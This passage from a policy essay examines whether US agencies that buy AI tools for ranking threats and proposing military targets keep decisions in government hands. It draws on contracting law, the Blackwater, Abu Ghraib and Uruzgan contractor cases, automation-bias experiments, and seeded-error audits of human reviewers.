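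A protest by Salient CRGT, which GAO decided in January 2026, shows how hard such a claim is to prove. The dispute was about the government's own use of AI to choose a contractor, which is a reserved decision. According to Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?*, the protester alleged that the agency had relied on AI "rather than agency evaluators" to judge the proposals, but abandoned the argument, apparently because it lacked the information to support it. GAO therefore didn't have to decide how much evaluation an agency may leave to a model, and it did not rule in favour of the practice. The case is also weak evidence about what the agency did.

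The next protester may have even less evidence. The law firm Burr & Forman describes a notice in which US Special Operations Command told bidders that it might use AI to summarize their proposals and highlight strengths, weaknesses and risks. The command promised that government staff would make every final judgment. It also said that it does not save the reports from the tool, which it called "an output-only system." In many competitions the strengths and weaknesses largely determine who wins, so a losing bidder would want to see those reports. Burr & Forman suggests that bidders ask about AI in their debriefings, the meetings in which an agency explains its choice.

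No acquisition rule yet covers this use of AI, and industry and legal experts have asked the FAR Council to write one, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026). The pending FAR rewrite would help a little, because a company that takes its protest to a higher level within the agency could receive a redacted copy of the evaluation if the agency chose to provide one. But *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul (RFO) continues to progress* (Perry and McCabe, 2026) also describes a new statement of purpose for the protest system, which emphasizes quick resolution and less "disruption to contract awards".

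People outside the competition can't sue under the policy letter, so they need another legal basis. The Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside arbitrary agency decisions, is more promising for some uses. A post from the Yale Journal on Regulation argues that agencies generally cannot buy a foundation model as a commercial product, use it to make regulations, and still comply with that act. An agency has to give reasons for its decisions, which is difficult if it bought the model on terms that don't let it find out how the model works. The post argues that neither OMB's memorandum on buying AI under President Biden nor its replacement under President Trump solved the problem. The same reasoning might help someone challenge a watchlist, but it would do little about a strike, because the act exempts military authority exercised in the field in time of war.

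### The constitutional limit on private power

The private nondelegation doctrine is the Constitution's own limit on handing government power to private parties. The leading case is Carter v. Carter Coal (1936). Congress had let the producers of most of the country's coal and representatives of most of its miners set working hours that bound everyone else in the industry. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the rule-makers were private parties whose interests were opposed to those of the people they regulated.

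Four years later, in Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins, the Court upheld a revised scheme. Boards of coal producers still proposed minimum prices, but a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. Since then the usual test has been whether the private body is subordinate to an agency that keeps the power to decide.

The Court applied that test in 2025 in FCC v. Consumers' Research. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects money from phone companies for a fund that subsidizes service for rural areas, poorer households, schools and libraries. Each quarter, a private nonprofit company estimates how much the fund will need, and the commission uses the estimate to set what the phone companies pay. The challengers argued that the commission was handing over its power to tax. The Court upheld the arrangement 6–3 because the company only advises the commission, which makes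 the decision.

On paper, an AI vendor easily passes this test. It has no legal power to rank a threat or approve a target, and an officer is free to ignore its software. But in the phone case, the commission wrote the rules for the company's estimates, and an accountant could redo the arithmetic. Neither is usually true of a learned model. An agency that cannot work out why a truck scored 0.91 has a weaker case for calling the vendor its subordinate.

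However, the Court considered the commission to be in control even though, under the commission's rules, the company's figures take effect if the commission does nothing for 14 days. If the commission's silence can count as a decision, clicking to approve a purchase after two seconds may count as well. The constitutional minimum therefore seems to be well below OFPP's standard of meaningful review, so a lawyer's advice that a purchase is constitutional doesn't show that it complies with the policy letter.

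The doctrine may not become a stronger check. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who joined the majority in 2025, wrote separately that she doubted it exists as an independent doctrine. It also concerns only power given to private parties, so it would not apply to a model that an agency built and ran itself.

### Whether the rule already reaches AI

Some of the wording supports treating AI as covered. The definition is about functions, the written determination mentions contractors' "work products" as well as their services, and the policy letter addresses whether officials really make the decisions. Special Operations Command seems to read the rule this way. In its notice, it accepted responsibility for inherently governmental functions and, in the same passage, promised that it "will not delegate decision-making authority to any AI tool".

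Under the narrower reading, the rule governs who does the work and leaves agencies free to choose their tools. Subpart 7.5 covers services, and its stated purpose is to keep contractors from performing functions reserved for government personnel. The FAR Council explained moving the subpart by distinguishing work that contractors may do from work that government personnel must do. Nobody thinks a radar manufacturer performs an inherently governmental function when an officer relies on the radar. If buying a tool counted as delegating to its maker, agencies would need a determination even for spreadsheet software.

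The narrower reading is better on procedure. The words "contracts for services" are plain, so an agency that licenses software does not have to write the determination. The reading is less convincing on substance, because the comparison with radar assumes that the supplier's work ends at delivery. A vendor that controls thresholds, categories and updates keeps making choices after the sale, and some of them affect which cases an official sees. These choices are contractor work whatever the agreement is called, and an official can apply the policy letter's tests to them. If the agency sets the thresholds itself and can freeze the version it uses, the software is much closer to an ordinary tool. The rule on contractors then adds little, and the important question is whether the official's approval is effective.

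## What happened when private contractors took on security work

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American agencies hired companies to guard diplomats, question prisoners and watch drone video. On paper, officials kept the important decisions in all three jobs, as they do now when software ranks targets. But their control was often weaker than the contracts suggested, though the contractors were not always at fault.

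### Armed guards at Nisour Square

The State Department hired Blackwater to protect its staff in Iraq. The department decided which officials travelled and set the rules for when guards could shoot. Blackwater supplied the guards and vehicles, and its own managers gave the guards their orders.

Around noon on September 16, 2007, a car bomb exploded in Baghdad near a place where a Blackwater team was escorting an American official. Nineteen other Blackwater guards drove four armed trucks to a checkpoint at the edge of the Green Zone, the fortified government district. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Blackwater Employee Sentenced to Life Imprisonment for Murder in 2007 Shooting*, their shift leader then disregarded an order from Blackwater's command and led them out to block traffic at Nisour Square, a busy roundabout. Seven of them opened fire, killing 14 unarmed civilians,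 including boys aged 9 and 11, and wounding at least 17 more people.

The company had given the order that the shift leader disregarded. The State Department was paying for the convoy but had nobody in it who could tell the guards to turn back.

The prosecutions took more than a decade. ASIS International's *Federal Jury Finds Blackwater Guards Guilty in 2007 Iraq Killings* (2014) reports allegations that the State Department gathered shell casings before any investigation and gave the guards limited immunity. Prosecutors charged six guards in 2008, and one pleaded guilty to manslaughter. A judge threw out the case against the others in 2009 because prosecutors had used statements the guards made to State Department investigators under a promise of protection. An appeals court revived the case in 2011. In 2014 a jury convicted Nicholas Slatten of murder and three others of manslaughter, but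 in 2017 an appeals court overturned Slatten's conviction and the others' 30-year sentences. Slatten's second trial ended with a hung jury and his third with a life sentence. The other three received new sentences of 151 to 180 months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Blackwater Employee RE-Sentenced for Fatal 2007 Shooting at Nisur Square* (2019).

President Trump pardoned all four Blackwater contractors on December 22, 2020. United Nations human rights experts said the pardons violated international law, according to JURIST's *UN rights experts say Trump Blackwater pardons violated US obligations* (2020).

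Part of the delay came from doubt about whether a federal court could try the guards. The Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act of 2000 covers people "employed by the Armed Forces" abroad, but these guards worked for the State Department. Congress extended the act in 2004 to other agencies' contractors, but only where their work supports the Defense Department's mission. The guards argued that protecting diplomats was the State Department's own job. The appeals court rejected that argument (Justia, *United States v. Slatten*, 2017), and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2018 (SCOTUSblog, *Slough v. United States*, 2018).

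Soon after the shooting, the State Department began sending its own agents with Blackwater's convoys and putting cameras in the vehicles. Iraq refused the company an operating licence in 2009. Controlling armed contractors remained a wider problem after Blackwater's work there ended. In February 2011, a commission Congress had set up was still proposing that federal employees accompany armed contractors to ensure command and control, according to Government Executive's *Wartime contracting commission details years of waste* (2011). Later that year, OFPP added some security work of this kind to its list of reserved functions.

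### Interrogators at Abu Ghraib and the CIA

In late 2003, American soldiers beat, stripped and sexually humiliated prisoners at Abu Ghraib, a prison west of Baghdad. The Army was short of interrogators and interpreters, so it used interrogators from CACI and interpreters from Titan, both private contractors. Army officers kept command of the prison and the power to approve harsher interrogation methods.

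Major General Antonio Taguba led the first major Army inquiry into the abuse at Abu Ghraib in 2004. He suspected that two Army officers and two contractors were directly or indirectly responsible. Major General George Fay led a second inquiry that year, which looked more closely at how the contractors came to work at the prison. The Army had obtained interrogators from CACI, a private company, through an Interior Department contract for information technology. About 35 percent of them had no formal military training in interrogation. The official responsible for monitoring the contract was not at the prison, and some witnesses thought that contractors were supervising soldiers.

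Courts-martial convicted eleven soldiers. Prosecutors charged no CACI or Titan employee over Abu Ghraib, and former detainees turned to civil suits.

The CIA delegated more than the Army did. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, it hired two psychologists, James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen, who had worked on Air Force training in how to resist interrogation. Neither had interrogated anyone outside that training, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2014 report on the CIA's interrogation program. They proposed methods that included waterboarding, used them on prisoners, and then helped judge whether the methods were working and whether a prisoner could endure more. In 2005 they formed a company, and the CIA outsourced nearly all of the program to it. The agency had paid the company $81 million when it ended the contract in 2009.

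CIA headquarters still authorized the methods, and Justice Department lawyers wrote opinions declaring them legal, so officials share the blame for what they approved. But much of what they knew about whether the methods worked came from the contractors selling them. The CIA disputed much of the Senate report, but it conceded that it should not have let contractors with a financial interest in further work assess the methods.

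In January 2009 President Obama restricted government interrogators to the methods in the Army's field manual, and Congress put a similar limit into law in 2015. Both limits apply to officials and contractors. A limit that applied only to contractors would have left officials free to use methods outside the manual.

### Video analysts and the Uruzgan airstrike

The Air Force flew five round-the-clock drone patrols in 2004 and 65 in 2014, and by 2010 an average patrol needed about 30 people to watch its video, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Reaping the rewards* (2015). The report identified ten companies linked to the supply of analysts. One agreed to provide 187 analysts to Air Force Special Operations Command. Under its contract, they were to "support targeting" but could not hold any position of command over military or civilian staff. An Air Force spokesman told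 the Los Angeles Times for its *Civilian contractors playing key roles in U.S. drone operations* (2011) that someone in uniform also had to review any contractor's analysis that contributed to a decision on a target.

These analysts, known as screeners, did the work that agencies now buy software to do. They watched a screen, reported what they saw and left the decision to someone else. On February 21, 2010, they were following three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, near a small American special forces unit. The screeners, in Florida, typed their reports into a chat window. A drone crew in Nevada read the messages and passed information by radio to a controller with the unit. An Army captain on the ground, who had no direct contact with the screeners, had to decide whether the vehicles were a threat.

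The lead screener worked for a contractor, SAIC, and oversaw six enlisted personnel. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, an essay that quotes extensively from the investigation file, reconstructs what happened to the team's reports:

- At 5:36 a.m. the screeners typed that there was at least one child near one of the vehicles. The drone's camera operator swore and doubted that children would be out at that hour.
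- Two minutes later they reported two children. The pilot told the controller about two "possible children", later explaining that the crew said "possible" when it was unsure.
- The crew thought it saw a scuffle in the back of a pickup truck. Without asking the screeners, the pilot reported the potential use of human shields.
- The screeners later identified an adolescent. The camera operator replied that "teenagers can fight".
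- When the screeners reported another weapon, the pilot took it as a sign that they now agreed with the crew.

The label for the whole situation changed in a similar way. The captain asked headquarters to declare an "AirTIC", an informal precaution that brings aircraft closer in case fighting starts. The helicopter crews heard "TIC", for "troops in contact", which means soldiers are already fighting. At the special forces headquarters in Kandahar, the officer on night duty had been in the job for three weeks and did not wake the senior officers.

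The captain ordered a strike, and helicopters hit the convoy, which was carrying more than 30 civilians. The strike killed up to 23 people and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, found that the drone crew had reported inaccurately and had "ignored or downplayed" signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. He also found that the command posts had failed to give the captain the evidence and analysis that the vehicles were not hostile.

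McHale accepted that a contractor has separate corporate interests but found that nothing the screeners did or failed to do had made the strike more likely. The contractor in this case had described the weapons only as "possible", reported children, and noted that the vehicles had turned away from the American troops. She later changed "children" to "adolescents", having judged them to be between 7 and 13. Army Special Operations Command suggested that contractors might avoid definite calls for fear of liability or trouble with their contract.

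But McHale had not expected to find a contractor in that position. According to the Los Angeles Times, the general asked her in an interview, "What company do you work for?"

The commander in Afghanistan reprimanded four officers, admonished two junior ones, and ordered new training. He also asked the Air Force to provide guidance on using drones and to investigate the crew. None of this reduced the use of contractors. In 2015 the Pentagon announced ten more Reaper drone patrols, which contractors would operate for surveillance only (Black, 2015, *Expanding Contracting*).

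The Uruzgan case shows the risk of relying on human approval. The captain had legal authority and several hours to decide, and he was patient, but he lacked an accurate account of what the screeners had seen because other people had edited it before it reached him. An AI system could reduce the number of intermediaries by showing its output directly to the person who decides. It could also make the problem worse if a platform displayed an uncertain detection as a red symbol on a map.

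### What the Commission on Wartime Contracting found

Congress created the Commission on Wartime Contracting in 2008 to examine contracting in the Iraq and Afghanistan wars. Its final report, *Transforming Wartime Contracting* (2011), estimated that waste and fraud had cost between $31 billion and $60 billion, or roughly 15 to 29 percent of the $206 billion that the government expected to spend on contracts and grants there by the end of fiscal year 2011. Most of the money went to things other than security, such as fuel, food, construction and logistics. Guard services accounted for about $3.8 billion up to the middle of that year, so the waste estimate reflects how the government managed contracts in general.

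The Defense Department, the State Department and USAID together had more than 260,000 contractor employees in Iraq and Afghanistan in 2010. Contractors sometimes outnumbered troops. Yet the number of contract specialists across the government had risen by only 3 percent between 1992 and 2009. The Commission on Wartime Contracting concluded that the government relied on contractors too much, because their numbers had overwhelmed its ability to plan and oversee their work. It also found that agencies had contracted out work that law or policy reserved for government staff. An Army survey for 2009 had identified some 2,000 such contractor positions in the Army's ordinary budget alone.

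The commission thought that even perfect compliance would not have been enough. In its view, the inherently governmental standard gave officials too little guidance in a war zone, and they tended to assume that any work outside the definition was suitable for a contractor. *Inherently Governmental Functions and Department of Defense Operations* (Luckey, Grasso and Manuel, 2009) divides government work into what officials must do, what they should do, and what private companies can properly do. The definition settles only what officials must do, which leaves open what else they should do.

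In its workforce instruction, the Defense Department treated rescuing security guards under attack as inherently governmental. The State Department did not, and planned to use contractors for rescue forces in Iraq after American troops left.

The commission recommended that agencies weigh the operational, political and financial risks before contracting out any work in a war zone, even work the law allows contractors to do. It also wanted agencies to have trained staff ready to deploy, because without them an official who decided a job was too risky to contract out could only cancel or postpone it. Likewise, an agency that concludes a vendor's AI model should not rank threats needs analysts who can.

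### The repairs and their effect

Congress dealt most directly with interrogation, passing a law in 2009 that bars contractors from interrogating prisoners in the Defense Department's custody. Contractors may still work as interpreters, report writers and technicians. The defense secretary can waive the ban for 60 days, with one 30-day extension, when national security requires it. The law wouldn't have stopped the CIA's psychologists, because it doesn't cover the agency's prisoners.

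There has been no known repeat of Abu Ghraib involving contract interrogators. But the United States also held far fewer prisoners after it left Iraq in 2011, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the ban. The ban's main advantage is that an auditor can check compliance by establishing whether a named contractor questioned a prisoner.

Criminal law changed less than it seemed to. Besides the 2004 extension that prosecutors used in the Blackwater case, Congress made contractors with American forces subject to courts-martial in military operations short of declared war, but the armed forces have hardly ever used that power. Bills to cover all federal contractors abroad, whatever their agency's mission, repeatedly failed to pass. The Blackwater convictions show that a court can punish contractors for crimes in a war zone. But that case took more than ten years, and few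 will be easier to prove, since the shooting happened by day in a crowded square with many witnesses, and a guard testified for the prosecution.

Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross led the work on the Montreux Document, which 17 countries including the United States and Iraq endorsed in 2008. It restates the existing legal duties of states that hire, host or are home to private military companies, and adds about 70 good practices on matters such as vetting, training and licensing. It is not a treaty and creates no new obligations. An industry code of conduct followed in 2010, and in 2013 companies, governments and campaign groups set up an association to monitor compliance.

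More than 700 companies signed the code, but far fewer joined the association and accepted its monitoring. Membership matters most when a large customer requires it, as the State Department did for its main protection contract. There is little evidence that the document or the code has reduced abuses, partly because nobody kept a reliable count of abuses beforehand. Companies that seek certification may also have been more careful to begin with.

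Agencies can refuse to rehire a bad company, which should also help keep contractors in line, but overloaded staff and fear of lawsuits can weaken that pressure. Jerome Traughber, a former Air Force program manager, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that officials scrutinized intelligence contractors closely and replaced poor ones quickly. But he conceded that thousands of contracts had overwhelmed contracting staff during the surge in Afghanistan. Daniel Gordon, a former head of the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, said officials avoid giving bad ratings because companies may sue, which makes the ratings "completely meaningless".

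### What contractor status added

Agencies had good reasons to hire these companies. The Air Force could not train people as fast as demand for drones grew, and keeping a Predator in the air for 24 hours took about 168 people in 2011. Contractors also brought experience. One analyst told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that airmen usually moved to another post just as they became competent, while most contractors were older and already knew what they were looking at. At Uruzgan, the contractor's team was more cautious than the military crew.

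Most of the 260,000 people working under contract in 2010 cooked, built, drove or translated without any scandal. Even Blackwater did what its contract required. Its founder, Erik Prince, told Congress in October 2007 that nobody under its protection had been killed. That month, staff of a House committee counted 195 incidents since 2005 in which Blackwater guards had fired their weapons, and the guards had fired first in more than 80 percent of them. The company was succeeding by the measure its customer cared about most, but its guards were harming Iraqis in nearby cars.

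Soldiers and officials have done similar things with no company involved. In 2005, US Marines killed 24 civilians in the Iraqi town of Haditha, and none of the Marines went to prison for the killings. Courts gave Blackwater's guards harsher sentences. At Abu Ghraib, soldiers committed much of the abuse, and at Uruzgan, the military made the decisive errors.

It would therefore be wrong to blame these harms on private employment in general. Its clearest effect was to weaken control over the people doing the work. Charles Blanchard, the Air Force's chief lawyer from 2009 to 2013, said that commanders can do much more about mistakes by people in uniform than about mistakes by contractors. A commander can discipline an airman directly but usually has to pursue a complaint about a contractor through the contract. At Abu Ghraib, soldiers were unsure who was in charge of whom. After Nisour Square,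 lawyers argued for years over whose mission the guards had been serving.

Using private contractors also changed who knew the most about the work. An analyst described experienced contractors as a "right-hand man" to the officials in charge, who relied on them because the contractors knew the subject better. Blanchard was comfortable with a few contractors among many people watching the same target, but uneasy about a contractor telling a commander where the target was unless the commander could confirm it from the data. A contractor whose claim the commander can't check is doing more than advising.

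### What carries over to AI vendors

When agencies lacked people to do a job, they turned to contractors by default, and then lacked people who could judge the contractors' work. A ranking model can cause almost the same loss of in-house skill in an intelligence office within a few years, as experienced analysts leave and new ones learn the job by reading the model's output. Military staff also rotate between posts, so the vendor may become the only party that knows why a threshold was set where it is.

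Unclear command takes a different form with software. Blackwater's guards got their orders from a company manager, whereas company engineers set a model's thresholds and update it, and they may never have met the officer relying on it. If the officer thinks a new version is missing too many trucks, he may have to file a support request. A government can largely prevent this by controlling the settings itself, which is easier than putting an official in every convoy.

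Secrecy is likely to be worse with AI vendors than it was with contractors. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism had to piece together what video analysts did from contracts released under freedom of information law, procurement records and CVs on job sites, and none of the companies it named gave a statement. But some of the analysts were willing to talk, and McHale could question the lead screener under oath about why she had changed "children" to "adolescents". An investigator can question a model too, but its answer may not accurately explain an earlier output. The useful evidence is in logs, test results and saved versions, and the vendor may own or control all of them.

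When an agency relies on a vendor's own tests to decide whether a model works, the vendor has a financial interest in the result, as the CIA's contract psychologists did. The CIA's experience suggests that someone without that interest should run the most important tests, using the agency's own cases.

Other parts of the contractors' record do not apply to AI models. A model doesn't panic or tire at the end of a 12-hour shift, and it has no contract to lose. It also lacks the conscience that made one contract analyst cautious. "Every call I make is a gamble," he said, "and I'm betting their life." Contractors in the same situation can also act differently from one another. Seven guards fired at Nisour Square while twelve in the same convoy did not, but copies of the same model with the same settings will tend to make the same mistake in every office that uses them.

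The criminal-law remedies depend on having a person to prosecute. Prosecutors could convict Slatten by proving that he shot a driver without provocation. A model has no criminal intent to prove, and no court can imprison it. Prosecutors would have to find an official, an executive or an engineer whose own conduct was a crime. Changing a threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 in a routine update would rarely be one.

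## Testing whether a human approval is a real decision

Most products that rank threats or propose targets comply with the 2011 policy letter only if officials can effectively reject their recommendations. An agency can test whether its officials are able to do this.

### The Pentagon's assurance and the September 2026 hearing

Department of Defense leaders say that people still make the lethal decisions. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to Newswav. He added that AI can do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions", the television station KTVZ reported.

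Both assurances could be true even if an officer approves a strike after two seconds. The department's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't rule that out. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, point out that the directive covers weapons but not software that analyses intelligence and recommends targets. A bill described in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) would write human oversight of AI weapons into federal law.

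On September 16, 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from universities, research institutes and human rights groups, and none from the Department of Defense. One came from Human Rights Watch, whose *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) had already warned that AI leaves people less time to verify targets and can weaken their judgment. With no department witness, the department's side of the argument comes from what Cooper and Hegseth had said months earlier. Whether a particular office's approvals are effective depends on facts an auditor can collect,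 and neither side's general claim can settle it.

### Six checks

| Check | What an auditor can ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Logged minutes for each review, including the busiest hour | Reviewers approve faster than they could open the evidence |
| Underlying evidence | The video, message or report behind the score | Reviewers see only a score and a summary |
| Training | Reviewers' results on practice cases with known answers | Training covers only how to operate the software |
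| Power to refuse | Past refusals, and what happened to the people who made them | Approving takes one click and refusing takes a form |
| Independent source | A sensor, database or analyst that did not feed the model | Reviewers check the model against its own inputs |
| Record of refusals | The reason for each refusal and what later proved true | The file contains only approvals |

An officer's power to refuse a recommendation depends partly on who gets blamed for mistakes. An officer who approves a bad recommendation can blame the software, but one who rejects a good recommendation and lets an attacker through doesn't have that excuse. An auditor can look for pressure to approve in promotion records, in cases where supervisors reversed refusals, and in the design of the approval screen.

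A reviewer needs an independent source to check a recommendation against. In February 2026, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. Former military officials blamed people, not AI, pointing to stale data that staff had curated and fed into the Maven targeting platform, according to Military Times. Lawmakers asked the Pentagon whether a human had verified the target's accuracy, Common Dreams reported. Even if someone had, a reviewer who compared the target with the same stale data would have found a match.

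### How much time each case gets

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations a day and ten reviewers each work a 12-hour shift checking them. Together they have 7,200 minutes, or 7.2 minutes per recommendation.

| Recommendations a day | Time per case with ten reviewers | Reviewers needed at 30 minutes per case |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.2 minutes | 42 |
| 2,000 | 3.6 minutes | 84 |

If each case needs 30 minutes, the original ten reviewers can handle only 240 a day. The table also overstates the time available, because it leaves out meals, briefings and shift handovers. If these took two hours of each reviewer's day, the time per case would fall from 7.2 minutes to 6. Cases also arrive unevenly, and if 300 came in one hour, the ten reviewers would have two minutes for each.

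An agency can find out how long a case needs by giving experienced analysts the raw material without the recommendation and timing them. Reviewers given less time may have to leave some of the evidence unchecked. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a test of limited checking, in which an AI model reviewed short financial briefs containing nine figures, some with one planted error. The model caught a third of the errors when it could look up only one figure in the original accounts, and all of them when it could look up all nine. People may be less reliable than that model, and they too are unlikely to catch an error in evidence they never open.

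The agency might object that few cases need 30 minutes. If reviewers spent that long on each of the 100 most serious cases, they would have about 4 minutes 40 seconds for each of the other 900. That division may be sensible, but someone has to choose the 100. If the agency uses the software's score to choose them, reviewers will give the least attention to the cases that the software wrongly rates as routine.

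AI could also give reviewers more time. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* suggests that, in a perfect world, AI could handle technical detail and free people for larger choices, such as whether an attack complies with the law of war. This would require an agency to spend the time it saves on longer reviews instead of more cases. The department seems more interested in expansion. In May 2026, its chief AI officer told a House subcommittee that the question was how to scale up AI-enabled warfighting (Stanley 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*).

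### Experiments on people who review AI advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In a 2022 security experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with help from an adviser. The bias varied with their background in AI, in a pattern resembling the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found that people making simulated decisions about whether to kill reversed their own identifications of enemies and civilians when a robot disagreed with them, even though it disagreed at random.

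In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the aircraft experiment with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly. The researchers then gave them a recommendation, attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and let them keep or change their answer.

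In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of trials and the public did so in 9.0 percent. Those percentages also count trials in which the AI was right. For only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the researchers' statistical model, which adjusts for differences such as practice scores, gives 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

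Training may explain the difference, though Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove it. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. That is sensible if the description is true, but a vendor that exaggerates its testing could mislead the reviewers who take testing most seriously.

The researchers also looked for algorithm aversion, the opposite error of rejecting good advice from a machine, and reported it in about 45 percent of trials for both groups. This is probably an overestimate, because they counted anyone who did not switch to the AI's answer, and the number of trials suggests that this included people who had agreed with it from the start. But algorithm aversion can be just as deadly. When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the crew had rejected the combat system's correct identification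 of the plane as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues.

The cadets knew that no one would die if they were wrong, and each judged ten aircraft, not hundreds. The experiment also could not measure what happens when software raises no alert and a person therefore does nothing, a common way to miss a threat.

Other research suggests that experts are less prone to automation bias when they do their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task, and the evidence was much weaker where specialists did realistic work. But in a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify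 Presence, Not Absence* (2026). Most experiments on human oversight use artificial tasks, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), so an agency cannot infer its own reviewers' error rate from published studies.

### Explanations and evidence

A vendor may offer to solve the problem by having the software explain its recommendations. In an experiment in *From Text to Trust* (2025), people used an AI model's predictions to help them predict strangers' incomes and whether offenders would commit another crime. Adding a language model's analysis did not significantly change their accuracy or how often they followed wrong advice.

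*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarizes a large experiment in which explanations from a language model made people rely more on its answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when they saw citations of sources or when a wrong explanation contained visible inconsistencies.

Showing how confident the model is can also improve judgment. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that in an experiment on high-stakes decisions, showing confidence helped people follow the AI when it was right and resist it when it was wrong, although they still tended to follow some wrong advice. *ContextBuddy* (2025) describes a tool for analysts who investigate alerts about computer intrusions. It presents evidence for and against each type of attack but recommends none, so the analyst has to reach a conclusion. Another method is to delay the recommendation until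 the person has had time to think, but this can lead experienced analysts to ignore good advice.

This research suggests that an agency writing a contract should ask for the source material and a measure of uncertainty rather than a paragraph of reasoning. The officer deciding about the truck by the drainage pipe needs to see the video and know that the model often mistakes farm vehicles for armed ones. A fluent account of why the truck is suspicious may only make the officer more willing to approve.

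### Why a rejection rate is ambiguous

Approval records alone can't show whether reviewers are evaluating a model's recommendations. If reviewers reject 2 percent of them, the model may be right 98 percent of the time and the reviewers may be catching the rest, or the model may be wrong far more often and the reviewers may be approving almost everything. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) makes a similar point about research, where agreement with an accurate system can be mere compliance.

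One test is to compare how often reviewers accept the model's recommendations with how often the model is right. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists an acceptance rate above the system's accuracy as a sign of excessive reliance. If a model is right 90 percent of the time and reviewers accept 98 percent of its recommendations, they are approving wrong recommendations in at least 8 percent of all cases. The accuracy figure has to come from the agency's own current cases, since a vendor's figure may be for a different region or an older version of the model.

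A high rejection rate isn't reassuring either. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with an AI that was right 75 percent of the time. People overrode it in 30.5 percent of trials. The AI was wrong in 9.7 percent of trials where they did so and right in the other 20.8 percent, so they caught about 39 percent of its errors but rejected 28 percent of its correct answers. At best they were right in about 64 percent of trials, and they would have done better by always accepting the AI's advice. A quota for refusals would push reviewers toward rejecting correct advice in the same way.

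### A seeded-error test

An agency can tell these cases apart by planting recommendations it knows are wrong. Airport security software does something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and recording whether screeners notice them.

Suppose the office with 1,000 recommendations a day rejects 20 of them. Over a month, a team that doesn't work for the vendor slips in 40 false cases. In one, the software recommends a strike on a truck that belongs to the base's own maintenance crew, and the video shows the crew's markings. Reviewers know that the office runs tests but cannot tell which cases are false. The system blocks every planted case from going further, whatever the reviewer decides.

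The reviewers reject 10 of the 40 planted errors, a catch rate of 25 percent. To find out how many of its 20 daily rejections are correct, the office gives them to other reviewers, who see neither the model's recommendation nor the first reviewer's decision. They agree with 15. If the first reviewers catch real errors at the same rate as planted ones, the model makes about 15 ÷ 0.25 = 60 errors a day, and 45 of them get through. If the first reviewers had caught 36 of the 40, the same 15 correct rejections would imply about 17 errors a day, with two getting through.

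Forty cases give only a rough estimate. A catch rate of 10 in 40 is consistent with a true rate from about 14 to 40 percent, so the model might be making fewer than 40 errors a day or more than 100. Even at the lower figure, the office's 2 percent rejection rate would not be evidence that the model was good.

The planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than real ones. To check, the office can give the second reviewers a random sample of approved cases, again without showing them the first decision. If they reject 9 of 200, that suggests about 44 errors among the day's 980 approvals, close to the estimate from the seeded test. If the two estimates differ widely, the office should examine the planted cases first.

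A second reviewer is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. An agency might likewise use a second company's model to flag cases for a closer look, though Litvak did not measure false alarms, which would take up reviewers' time.

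All seven errors that every system missed were places where Litvak had deleted something from the paper. A good test should therefore include cases where the software has left out a fact that would change the decision, such as an earlier sighting of children in the truck.

The office can repeat the test at 500, 1,000 and 2,000 recommendations a day. If the catch rate falls sharply between two of those volumes, the office knows roughly how many recommendations its reviewers can handle and can set a daily limit below that number.

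## Selecting and approving military targets

Neither federal list of reserved functions includes choosing targets, so an official has to split targeting into steps and apply the policy letter's tests to each step.

### From objective to assessment

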